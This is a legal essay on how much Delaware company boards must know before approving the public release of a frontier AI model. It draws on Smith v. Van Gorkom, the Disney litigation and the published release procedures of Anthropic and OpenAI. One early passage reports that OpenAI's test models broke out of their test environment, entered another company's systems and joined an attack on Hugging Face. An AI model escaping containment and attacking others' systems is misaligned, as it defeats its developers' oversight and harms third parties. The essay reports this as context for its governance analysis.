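# What information boards need to meet a duty of care over AI model releases

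## Model releases, company boards and the duty of care

The duty of care requires a company's directors to act on an informed basis and with due deliberation when they make decisions for the company. Delaware's courts have worked out what it means over several decades, mostly in disputes about mergers and other deals. Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models are Delaware corporations, and their directors can face a decision about whether to release a model to the public that might, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. No Delaware court appears to have ruled on such a release, so working out how much directors must know before approving one means reasoning by analogy from cases about other businesses, including an ice cream maker and a lessor of railcars.

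### Frontier models and their release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability that any developer has reached. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models are examples. Developers usually release a model in stages. The first is internal use, when staff test the model and use it for work such as writing code. Next comes limited access for selected customers or outside testers, and then general access for anyone who signs up. A few developers also let the public download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and after that no one can withdraw the model.

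An AI model can do harm while it is still being tested, and a board that first hears of it shortly before the public launch has missed that stage. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their closed test environment and got into another company's systems. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reports that about 700 AI agents (copies of a model working on their own) took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

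Companies learn about a model's risks largely from evaluations, which test what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, testers may try to persuade a model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. When the developer releases the model, it reports test results and safeguards in a public document called a system card. A risk report must go further and combine the evidence on capabilities, threats and safeguards into a judgment of overall risk. A company's safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is its published policy on how it assesses severe risks and decides on development and release.

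Directors work from a board packet, the written material they receive before a meeting. The packet can include the full system card or only a one-page summary, and outsiders seldom find out which.

### The board, the officers and Delaware law

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute places the business of every Delaware corporation under the direction of its board. *The Delaware Way*, the state's short guide to its corporate law, includes overseeing long-term strategy and hiring and firing the executive officers among the board's tasks. The officers, led by the chief executive, run the company from day to day. They too owe the company duties of care and loyalty, but they are also its agents. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024), a judge of the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company disputes, pointed out that an officer may have to comply with a board's decision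 even if the officer would have chosen differently. So a board that votes to delay a launch can generally expect the chief executive to delay it.

Directors depend almost entirely on management for the information they use to judge the company, as Bafus, Bell and Grasso (2026) observe in *AI in the Boardroom*, a law firm's note for directors. This dependence is probably greater than usual at a model developer, because the people who understand the test results are the staff who built the model and ran the tests. The officers seeking the board's approval will often have chosen which facts it sees.

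Directors sometimes intervene in releases. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has a board Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would permit it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a delay, Not For Private Gain reports. Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Anthropic's prospectus is less clear about who has the final say over a release.

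Delaware law matters here because of the internal affairs doctrine. Under this doctrine, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs the relations among the company, its directors, officers and stockholders, even if the company does most of its business elsewhere. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the doctrine over a California statute that imposes some of California's corporate rules on out-of-state companies whose business and stockholders are mostly Californian. A commentator on JD Supra, a site for lawyers' articles, is not convinced that California courts will follow. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so the question is not quite settled for them.

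The doctrine is also limited to what directors owe the company and its stockholders. Someone harmed by a model would sue under other law, and a safety statute such as California's SB 53 can expose the company to penalties wherever it is incorporated.

Delaware is the usual choice of home for large American companies; a majority of the Fortune 500 are there, as The Jerusalem Post notes. The leading AI developers mostly fit the pattern:

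- OpenAI moved its business into a new Delaware public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, in October 2025, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.
- Anthropic PBC is a Delaware public benefit corporation too, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before it sold shares to the public.
- Meta gave Delaware as its state of incorporation in Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors.
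- Alphabet, the parent of Google, and Amazon both gave Delaware in their annual reports for 2024.
- Microsoft gave Washington State in its annual report for the same year.
- SpaceX is a Texas corporation, as the cover of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows. It matters here because it owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in a deal that closed in February 2026 according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*.

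Judges applying Texas or Washington law may find Delaware's cases useful but need not follow them. The discussion of directors' duties below therefore applies to SpaceX and Microsoft only by analogy.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...". Directors of an ordinary corporation have narrower duties. A Meta stockholder argued that the company's directors should weigh the harm Meta does to the economy as a whole, because most stockholders own shares in many companies. Laster dismissed the claim, reasoning that the directors owe their duties to Meta and to its stockholders as owners of Meta. On that view, an ordinary board can consider harm to outsiders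 but must connect that harm to the company's own long-term value.

### What directors owe

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before making a decision. The State of Delaware limits this requirement to material information, meaning relevant facts important enough that directors would want them before deciding. It adds that directors should critically review what management gives them and "not accept it blindly". For a model release, most of the argument is about which facts are material. A developer may hold thousands of pages of test logs on a single model, and no sensible reading of the duty would require directors to read them all.

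The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company and not for a private interest. It prohibits more than self-dealing. For instance, directors may not cause the company to break the law because doing so is profitable.

The duty of loyalty includes a duty of oversight, which lawyers usually call Caremark after the 1996 case that established it. Directors must make a good-faith effort to have a reporting system and to act on its warnings. Bafus and colleagues write that a board can fail in two ways, by never setting up any reporting system or by consciously neglecting to monitor the one it has. Unlike the duty of care, this duty applies even when the board is not voting on anything. Suppose a model misbehaves badly in internal testing in March and the board first considers its release in June. The duty of care concerns what the directors learned in June, while the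 duty of oversight concerns whether the company had any channel through which the news would have reached them in March.

Commentators think the duty of oversight could cover the dangers of AI models. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* suggests that claims for breach of this duty may succeed after a sustained failure of oversight, including at companies where AI is central to the business. Bafus and colleagues expect courts may extend the duty to AI as they have to other technology risks. However, their note deals mainly with companies that use AI, and the dangers it lists, such as breaches of privacy, are milder than those in a frontier developer's risk report. If the duty applies to ordinary users of AI, the case for applying it to developers should be stronger, though this is a legal argument rather than a court holding.

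Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors decided on an informed basis, in good faith and for the company's benefit. Unless a stockholder who sues can rebut that presumption, the court checks only that the decision was rational, meaning that it was one logical way to pursue the company's aims. A decision can pass this test even if it turned out badly or the judge would have decided differently.

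### What directors should do and what a court will penalise

The Court of Chancery distinguished the standard of conduct from the standard of review in *In re Trados* (2013), a case about the sale of a software company. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* reprints the passage. The standard of conduct describes what directors are expected to do. The standard of review is the test a court applies to decide whether they did it, so it determines what a plaintiff must plead and later prove. The court added that the standard of review is always the more forgiving of the two.

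For the duty of care, Delaware courts usually ask whether the directors were grossly negligent, a standard close to reckless indifference. The State of Delaware describes gross negligence as a drastic departure from what one would expect of a careful fiduciary. The standard is deliberately lenient because stockholders want directors to take risks in good faith, and directors would take too few if they feared a lawsuit over each one that failed. Courts review more strictly when a majority of the directors have a conflict of interest in a deal, and the directors may then have to prove that the deal was entirely fair.

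Laster connects the distinction to questions that the US Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter posed about fiduciaries, people whom the law obliges to act for someone else's benefit. The first two are to whom fiduciaries owe duties and what those duties are, which the standard of conduct determines. The next is whether they have failed in those duties, which a court decides by applying the standard of review. The consequences of failure are a matter for the law of remedies.

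A board might approve a release based on a summary that omits the model's worst test result, without asking whether any test went badly. A careful director would have asked, so the board would have fallen short of the standard of conduct. A stockholder who sued would still have to show gross negligence, and one unasked question may well not amount to that. Even a stockholder who showed it might collect nothing from the directors, because most Delaware companies have an exculpation clause in their charters that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Delaware courts have made disinterested directors pay damages for a lack of care only once, in the 1985 case that Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* introduces.

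This is why people who argue about AI boards so often talk past each other. A company's lawyer, applying the standard of review, can be right that the directors face almost no risk of liability, while a critic, applying the standard of conduct, is also right that they approved the release without knowing what they should have known. A director who wants to know what to ask for needs the standard of conduct. The standard of review marks only the point below which a court might step in, and a board could do its job poorly while staying above it.

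### The sample release

The following case is invented. It does not describe any real company.

A Delaware public benefit corporation plans to release a new frontier model to the public in ten days. Its board meets for two hours to decide whether to approve the launch. Management gives a 20-minute talk with twelve slides. The directors learn that the company made 300 attempts to defeat the safeguards that keep the model from helping with biological weapons, and that none succeeded. An outside evaluator also tested the model, but for only five working days and on a near-final version. Two of the nine internal reviewers objected to the release in writing. A rival is expected to launch its own model, and management wants to launch first.

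The safeguards held in all 300 attempts, an outside evaluator examined the model, and seven of the nine reviewers raised no written objection. A director could vote yes in good conscience on those facts. But they do not include who made the attempts or how skilled they were, what changed in the model after the outside evaluation, or what worried the other two reviewers. Nor is it clear what the company would lose by waiting ten more days, or what could go wrong in that time if the rival launches first.

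What should these directors ask for before they vote?

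## What Delaware courts count as an informed decision

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the best-known Delaware case on informed decisions, a board met for two hours, heard a 20-minute talk from its chief executive and approved the sale of the company. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors were grossly negligent. The board in the sample release also meets for two hours and hears a 20-minute talk, but its directors know several things that the earlier board did not. How much the case helps or hurts them depends on its details.

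### Smith v. Van Gorkom

Trans Union earned most of its money by leasing railcars. Its taxable income was too low to use the tax credits it had built up. Jerome Van Gorkom, its chairman and chief executive, was approaching the mandatory retirement age of 65 and began to consider selling the company.

The sale price came from a calculation about debt. In September 1980 the chief financial officer, Donald Romans, told senior managers that his staff had made a rough study of a leveraged buyout, in which a buyer borrows most of the price and repays it out of the company's own cash flow. The buyout looked easy at $50 a share and very difficult at $60. Van Gorkom said he would take $55 for his own 75,000 shares. He then had the company's controller work out whether a buyer who paid $55 a share, or $690 million in all, could pay off the loans within five years. The controller found that $50 million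 to $80 million would still be owed. Although nobody had worked out what the company was worth, Van Gorkom took the $55 figure to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially, and within a week Pritzker was ready to offer it.

Pritzker wanted an answer by the evening of Sunday, September 21. On Friday, Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon the next day without telling most of the directors its purpose. An hour before the meeting, he told the senior managers about the proposed sale, and almost all of them opposed it. Romans thought the price was too low.

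According to the court's opinion in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, Van Gorkom did not tell the directors at the meeting that he had suggested the $55 price himself, or how he had arrived at it. They had no written summary of the terms, and the merger agreement arrived too late for them to study. Romans told them that $55 was at the bottom of his range for a fair price. No director asked him why or asked to see his study. The board approved the deal, and Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party he was hosting. Neither he nor any other director had read it.

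Stockholders sued, and the Court of Chancery sided with the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed 3–2. The majority found that the directors knew too little about Van Gorkom's part in setting the price and nothing about the company's intrinsic value. They had also approved the sale in two hours, without notice and without an emergency.

The directors had some reasonable defences, including that the price was 48% above the stock's last closing price. But they themselves believed that the market undervalued Trans Union, so they could not judge whether $55 was fair by comparing it with the market price. They also said that they had arranged a market test by leaving 90 days for better offers to come in, but the court found that the agreement did not allow the company to seek such offers or give other bidders private information. Their lawyer had apparently advised them that the law did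 not require an outside valuation. The court agreed, and added that managers are often better placed than outsiders to value a business, but this board had no valuation from anyone.

Justice McNeilly, in dissent, compared the majority's opinion to an "advocate's closing address to a hostile jury". He accepted its statement of the law but objected to how it applied that law to these directors. The five inside directors had worked at Trans Union for a combined 116 years. The five outside directors had a combined 78 years as chief executives, and one had taken part in more than 30 takeovers. In July the board had reviewed a five-year forecast, and in August it had heard the results of an 18-month consultants' study of every subsidiary. After the deal became public, an investment bank looked for other buyers among some 150 companies, and the search ended with no firm offer above $55. McNeilly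 thought directors like these could make a sound decision on the spot. Justice Christie also dissented, more briefly.

Experienced directors do need less explanation than new ones. The majority answered that knowing a business well is different from knowing what the whole company would sell for. Nobody had mentioned the forecast or the consultants' study at the meeting, and neither one estimated the company's value. The dissenters' argument would probably be weaker for an AI developer's board, because even a director who has served for ten years has no experience with a model that finished training last month.

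### The four parts of the test

The majority took its rule from *Aronson v. Lewis*, which the same court had decided a year earlier. Directors must inform themselves, before making a business decision, "of all material information reasonably available to them". The Delaware Supreme Court restated the rule in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000) and repeated the passage in *In re The Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation* (2006). Under that passage, courts will not defer to directors whose process was grossly negligent, which includes "the failure to consider all material facts reasonably available".

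In *Brehm*, the court defined material facts as those that are relevant and of enough magnitude to be important to directors in carrying out their duty of care. It distinguished this from the test for what a company must tell its stockholders, which depends on what a reasonable stockholder would consider important in deciding how to vote. Directors therefore do not need to know every fact. They do not have to read every document either, since the court accepted in a *Van Gorkom* footnote that a board can approve a contract without reading it word for word, provided there is credible evidence from the time that the directors knew what they were doing.

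Judges can disagree about whether even an enormous sum is material. In *Brehm*, the court treated the size of a Disney severance payment as material on the facts the plaintiffs alleged. After a trial, the Court of Chancery called the payment immaterial for a company with $19 billion in revenue. The Supreme Court then declined to decide the question.

Directors are not at fault for missing facts that were not **reasonably available**. In *Van Gorkom*, Romans was in the room and could have explained that his study was never meant to value the company. The board could also have paused the meeting for a few hours, called its investment bank or asked Pritzker for more time, and the court criticised it for considering none of these. So a fact can be reasonably available even if getting it would take a question or a short delay. The result of a test that no one yet knows how to run is presumably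 not available.

Directors cannot use what they learned after a decision to show that it was informed. Trans Union's board reviewed the whole history of the deal in January 1981, but the court judged the board's vote of the previous September on what the directors could have known then. The court accepted that a board can sometimes cure an uninformed decision by reconsidering it in time, but by January Trans Union had a binding contract and could not simply walk away. The same rule protects directors from being judged in hindsight. If users discover a way around a model's safeguards a month after launch, and no reasonable inquiry would have revealed it earlier, the discovery does not make the board's decision uninformed.

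The *Van Gorkom* majority adopted gross negligence, rather than ordinary carelessness, as the standard for deciding whether directors were informed. It compared this standard with the language of older cases, one of which asked whether directors were "so far without information" that their judgment was unintelligent and unadvised, and another whether they had acted recklessly and outside the bounds of reason. Gross negligence does not require a bad motive. Nobody accused most of Trans Union's directors of wanting anything but a good price, and the court considered their motives irrelevant to whether they were informed.

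Under *Cede v. Technicolor* (1993), which concerned the sale of a film-processing company, directors lose the presumption in their favour if a plaintiff proves all this. They must then prove that the deal was entirely fair, and the plaintiff does not first have to prove that the lack of care caused a loss. That makes sense for a sale, where a judge can examine the price and the bargaining. It is much less clear what it would mean for a model release to be "entirely fair" to stockholders.

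### The Disney litigation

In 1995 Disney hired Michael Ovitz, a Hollywood talent agent, as its president on a five-year contract. It dismissed him without cause after 14 months and owed him about $130 million. Stockholders argued that the directors on the compensation committee had approved the contract without knowing how large this payment could be.

In *Brehm*, the Supreme Court described the directors' process as "casual, if not sloppy and perfunctory", according to a summary on FindLaw, a legal information site, and allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite their complaint. The case went to a 37-day trial. Chandler (2005), in *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation*, ruled for the defendants on every claim, and the Supreme Court affirmed the ruling the next year.

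The committee's work was unimpressive. It met for an hour and also had other business to cover. Its members received a sheet of the main terms but not the draft contract. The outside pay consultant did not attend, and nobody called him, although he was available by telephone. One director, Raymond Watson, had prepared spreadsheets of what Ovitz's stock options might be worth, but two of the four members could not remember seeing them at the trial nine years later.

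Yet the members could roughly estimate what an early dismissal would cost. The term sheet listed the severance payments, including about $40 million in cash. They knew the value of options that Disney had granted to other executives. They also knew that Ovitz was giving up $150 million to $200 million in commissions and wanted protection if the job did not work out. Watson testified that he had shared his spreadsheets and explained them, and the trial judge believed him.

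The Delaware Supreme Court then described how a careful committee would have acted. Every member would have received a spreadsheet, prepared with an expert's help, showing what Ovitz could receive in each foreseeable circumstance. It would have included the cost of dismissing him without cause in each of the five years. The expert, or a director who understood the subject, would have explained the figures, and the committee would have attached the spreadsheet to its minutes. The court thought that if the committee had done this, there would have been no basis for litigation over what its members knew.

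Chandler criticized the directors' conduct as well short of best practice, but he refused to treat best practice as the legal standard. He compared directors to doctors, whom courts hold only to competent practice.

The two cases seem to differ in what the directors actually knew. Disney's committee had a rough but usable idea of the worst case, while Trans Union's board had no information about the value of what it was selling. The Disney directors were not held liable for lacking a sheet that would have been relatively easy to prepare, but without it they had to rely on a colleague's memory and a judge's willingness to believe it.

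A board could ask for a similar sheet before a model release. It might set out what would happen if the safeguards held, if users found a way around them, or if someone stole the weights, with estimates of the harm and of how quickly the company could respond. These estimates would be far less certain than the value of a severance package, but directors could still use them to see how bad the outcomes could be, which is what was argued over in Disney.

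The gap between good practice and liability may have widened since 1985. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* expresses doubt that a Delaware court would impose liability on the facts of *Van Gorkom* today. It says that the doctrine is the same but courts apply it differently, and notes that the legislature responded to the case by allowing exculpation.

### From mergers and pay to model releases

Neither case involved a dangerous product. The argument for applying them to a model release has several premises, and some are stronger than others.

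Delaware law is close to settled that directors owe the duty of care whenever they make a business decision. The rule in *Aronson* refers to business decisions in general, and the courts applied it to hiring and pay in *Disney*. *Van Gorkom* complicates this because the court also relied on Delaware's merger statute, which requires the board itself to approve a merger agreement but has no equivalent provision for product launches.

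The argument next assumes that releasing a frontier model is a business decision by the board. This is hard to dispute if the board votes on the release. If it leaves the decision to the officers, there may be no board decision for a court to examine under the duty of care, and the argument has to rest on the board's delegation or oversight instead.

The argument also holds only if facts about a model's dangers are material. The value of Trans Union was material because the board was deciding whether to accept a price for it. A board that approves a release is deciding whether to expose the public and the company to what the model can do, so evidence about its capabilities and safeguards seems just as material. This is easiest to argue for a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider the people affected. For directors of an ordinary corporation, the same facts would matter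 because harm could lead to lawsuits, regulatory action and lost customers. A small chance of a very large harm could be material for either kind of corporation, though the disagreement over Ovitz's payment is a reason not to be too confident about how a judge would rule.

Those facts must also be reasonably available, and the analogy is strong on this point. The company's own staff usually design the tests, run them and write up the results, so obtaining those facts should be easier than valuing a conglomerate.

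The conclusion is that directors who approve a release without asking for such facts have failed to inform themselves, and that in a bad enough case they are grossly negligent. The claim of gross negligence is the weakest part of the argument. By 1980 any experienced director knew that a board selling a company should have some idea of its value. There is no equally settled practice for releasing a frontier model, and an omission is harder to call reckless when nobody has agreed on what a competent board would do. This may change as developers publish more about how they make these decisions. It would already be easier to criticise a board that ignored its own company's published procedure.

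### Objections to the analogy

A board need not treat each minor model update like a merger, but a model with dangerous new abilities calls for similar care. A company sells itself once, while an AI developer may release several models a year, and boards do not vote on every new product. The Disney courts let a committee approve Ovitz's pay without the full board. Directors who have already approved five similar models may also need less background for the sixth. However, how often a developer releases models is a poor guide to how much any one release matters. Results for an earlier model do not establish how a more capable one behaves, much as Trans Union's forecast did not establish its sale value.

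A better objection is that a company can partly reverse a release. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can restrict it, improve its safeguards or switch it off. Mistakes then do less harm, so directors can reasonably decide with less information than they would need if the release were permanent.

Trans Union's directors similarly argued that they could always accept a better offer, and the court looked closely at whether they could. In October 1980 the board approved changes to the merger agreement without seeing them, believing they would free the company to look for other buyers. The changes did allow it to look, but Trans Union could leave the Pritzker deal only if it had completed a better one or signed a definitive agreement for one. General Electric's credit company was prepared to offer $2 to $5 more per share but needed another 60 to 90 days, which Pritzker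 refused to give.

A board that relies on its ability to withdraw a model should therefore find out whether the company would notice misuse, who can order a withdrawal, and how long it would take. Even a quick withdrawal cannot take back instructions that a user has already copied.

The objection fails altogether if the company releases the weights for download, because the company cannot then recall the copies, repair their safeguards or see how people use them. Trans Union could at least have broken its contract and faced a lawsuit. A developer has no equivalent way out after publishing a model's weights, so its directors have the strongest reason to settle their doubts before the vote.

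The board's duty to be informed applies even though no stockholder vote follows a release. *Van Gorkom* separately held that the directors had failed to give stockholders the material facts before they voted on the merger, and that holding does not apply to a release. But the court also said that directors could not leave the decision to the stockholders alone, so the duty to be informed does not depend on a vote. Disney's hiring of Ovitz needed no stockholder vote, and neither did the sale in *Gimbel v. Signal*, a 1974 case that the *Van Gorkom* majority found similar to its own. Signal's board approved the $480 million sale of an oil and gas subsidiary after a couple of hours, on a day and a half's notice and without a current appraisal, and the Court of Chancery temporarily blocked it. If anything, the lack of a vote makes the board's own inquiry more important, since no one else in the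 company's structure will review the decision.

### Applying the test to the sample release

The directors in the sample release do not know who made the 300 failed attempts to bypass the safeguards. This information is probably material, because failures by novices would be weak evidence of what a trained biologist could do. The changes made to the model since the outside evaluation could also be material, depending on how large they were. The reasons for the two written objections could be material too, particularly if they concern biological weapons rather than something like the wording of the launch announcement.

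Almost all of this information is reasonably available. The staff who ran the tests can describe the testers, the engineers can list the changes, and the two objections are already in writing. A second outside evaluation, however, might not fit into ten days. Whether the directors should wait for it depends on what they learn from the easier questions and on the consequences of a delay. They need the answers before they vote, so a promise to send them the objections after the launch would not help. Approving the release on the condition that the launch waits for a further board decision might help.

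The resemblance to *Van Gorkom* goes beyond the length of the talk and the meeting. Van Gorkom's $55 came from a calculation about loan repayments, but the board treated it as a measure of the company's value. Similarly, if engineers designed the 300 attempts to check that a filter was working, the results would not show whether a determined attacker could get past it. In both cases, a director could have found out what the number measured by asking where it came from. Both boards also faced outside pressure, from Pritzker's deadline in one case and the rival's expected launch in the other.

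Other facts favour the sample board. Its directors know what they are voting on and have twelve slides in front of them. They have some evidence on the central question, including an outsider's work, whereas Trans Union's directors had no valuation. Management has told them that two reviewers objected, while Trans Union's directors did not hear how strongly senior managers opposed the sale. That disclosure also counts against the sample board, because directors who know that written objections exist have little excuse for not reading them.

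On these facts a stockholder would probably fail to prove gross negligence. The board's information is incomplete but bears on the right question, and after Disney that is likely to be enough. The stockholder's case would be much stronger if the directors asked nothing, or if someone proposed reading the objections and the board declined so it could launch before the rival. It would also be stronger if the company were releasing the weights. As a matter of good practice, the directors should clearly put off the vote for a day or two to get the missing facts, since they have ten days. The court criticised Trans Union's board for not using even the 36 or so hours left under Pritzker's deadline.

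## Who approves a release, and whose interests they must weigh

In the sample release, the board votes on the launch, so its directors must inform themselves about it. At the companies that have published their procedures, the chief executive or other senior staff usually decide, and the duty to make an informed decision falls on them. The directors are then accountable for how they delegated the decision and how well they oversaw it afterwards.

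### How a board delegates a decision

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute lets a board either manage the company's business itself or direct the people who do. Under section 141(c), the board can set up committees of one or more directors and give them almost all of its powers. The main exceptions are changing the bylaws and approving steps that need a stockholder vote, such as a merger. A model release is neither, so a board can leave the decision to a committee or to the chief executive.

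A court would treat these two choices differently. Committee members are directors and must inform themselves just as the full board would. The Disney litigation therefore depended on what the four members of the compensation committee knew about Ovitz's contract. A chief executive who approves a release acts as an officer. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009) that officers owe the same duties of care and loyalty as directors, so the chief executive also needs the material facts. But in that case, the only board decision a court could examine is the decision to delegate.

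In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court reasoned that an informed board can use its business judgment to delegate a task, and that it keeps its authority even if stepping in would be expensive. A stockholder had challenged the employment contract of James Donald, the chief executive of DSC Communications. The contract put Donald in charge of running the company and promised him a large payment if the board interfered unreasonably. The court rejected the stockholder's argument that the directors had given away their power because using it could now cost the company so much.

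*Aronson v. Lewis*, the source of the rule on material information, also limits the business judgment rule to directors who acted or consciously chose not to act. Courts would probably respect the choice of a board that studied a release procedure, asked how the chief executive would use it and then approved it. The rule would not protect a board that had never discussed who approves releases, because that board would not have made a decision.

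The law gives directors an incentive to leave a release to the chief executive and learn less about the model, because doing so could make them harder to sue. If directors vote on the release, they have to learn about the model or risk a claim of gross negligence. If they leave the decision to the chief executive, a stockholder who objects to the release generally has to show that they breached the duty of oversight, which requires proof of bad faith. Exculpation weakens this incentive, because it usually spares directors from paying damages for a lack of care but never for bad faith.

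### Anthropic's procedure

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026. Under it, staff experts assess the risks and draft a risk report, which colleagues and usually some outsiders criticise. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any release plans that follow from it. After approving the report, they send it, with their decision and the internal comments, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the directors.

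In the ordinary case, the policy guarantees only that directors will hear about the decision after the officers have made it. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than with each new model, so a model could be public for months before a report covers it. If a new model is significantly more capable than those whose main risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases the model, but the policy does not require it to send that analysis to the board.

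The board and the trust must both approve the risk report if a major role in the decision to release is played by a marginal-risk argument, which holds that a release adds little risk because other developers' models already pose the same risk. This exception makes sense because such an argument can justify releasing a model that the company itself considers dangerous, and officers who are competing with those developers are poorly placed to judge it alone.

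But the policy also leaves judgment calls about its meaning to the Responsible Scaling Officer, so the people who want to proceed may decide whether their own argument is "major" enough to need the board's consent. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) says investors should ask who makes sure the company gets the required approvals first. That task appears to fall to the same officer, who oversees how the company carries out the policy. Directors who disagreed with the officers' reading could object once they saw the report, but the model might already be on sale by then.

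The board does approve every change to the policy, after consulting the trust. A court would probably treat this approval as the directors' real decision about releases, because it gives two officers the power to decide on them. A stockholder could ask what the directors knew when they delegated that power, including how often the officers expected to need a marginal-risk argument. Anthropic had once planned for the board to approve evaluations in advance, but it dropped the idea in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often.

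### Whether Anthropic's board or trust can stop a release

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Under the structure described in its prospectus, the trust elects a majority of the directors (four of seven, according to Stokel-Walker). The seven founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Dario Amodei sits on the board, and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs it.

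The board's safety and risk committee helps it oversee the safety and security of the models. In October, the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*). The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July, and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

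Commentators disagree about whether any of these people can stop a release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus four days later. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on releases. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

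The board can almost certainly stop a release. Section 141(a) puts the company's business under the board's direction unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise, and directors who approved a policy can still tell the chief executive to hold back a model that the policy would allow. They do not need an explicit mandate to do so. Frazier is right in the narrower sense that the policy does not require officers to ask the board before an ordinary release. The directors could pass a resolution requiring this.

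The trust's position is weaker. It can withhold approval when the officers rely heavily on a marginal-risk argument. It can also request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers, powers that Anthropic (2026) added in April. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, so trustees who wanted an outside opinion before approving a report might have to delay the decision for a month. In other cases, the trust must act through the directors it elects. It can replace them, but that is a slow way to stop a launch ten days away.

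The trust's right to elect most of the board also gives it less control if it leaves a seat empty. In early October one of its four seats was vacant, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. If the board had split evenly over a release, Amodei, as chief executive, could therefore have decided the matter.

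### OpenAI's procedure

Stokel-Walker reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman or a designated substitute then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. These steps come from the company's Preparedness Framework, whose April 2025 version also allows the board to reverse the decision.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee gets its power to halt a release from a separate source, a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI made in October 2025 with California's attorney general, who was reviewing the company's restructuring. Under the memorandum, the committee can also require changes to safety measures.

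Accounts differ on whether Altman or the committee has the final word. Read together, the framework and the memorandum let Altman approve a release without the committee's consent, but they also let the committee stop a release he has approved. The committee can do this only if it learns enough about the model in time. OpenAI said in 2024 that its leaders would brief the committee on the evaluations for major releases. This helps, but a briefing could contain as little information as the twelve slides in the sample release.

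The committee belongs to the nonprofit, so it is not a committee of OpenAI Group's own board under section 141(c). Zico Kolter, its chair, sits only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. If the committee reviews a model and allows its release, that does not count as an informed decision by the company's directors. They might be able to rely on the committee's work, but they would need to know what it found.

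Many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, which should help information pass between the two. However, Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, worries that these directors will find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The nonprofit has strong formal control because it can appoint and remove every director of the company, but its own directors must be willing to use that power.

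### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have published less about who decides. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) allows the general release of a model that reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. The examples of such bodies in an earlier version were all internal councils at Google or Google DeepMind. Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) leaves the choice to a group of senior leaders, who can approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) makes "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers but does not appear to name anyone who approves a release.

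None of these versions seems to give the parent company's board a vote on releases. That is less surprising at Alphabet or Meta, whose boards also oversee other businesses, than at OpenAI or Anthropic. Without a vote, directors of these companies would rarely face a claim that they approved a release without enough information, so any case against them would usually be about oversight.

### Two decisions to hold back

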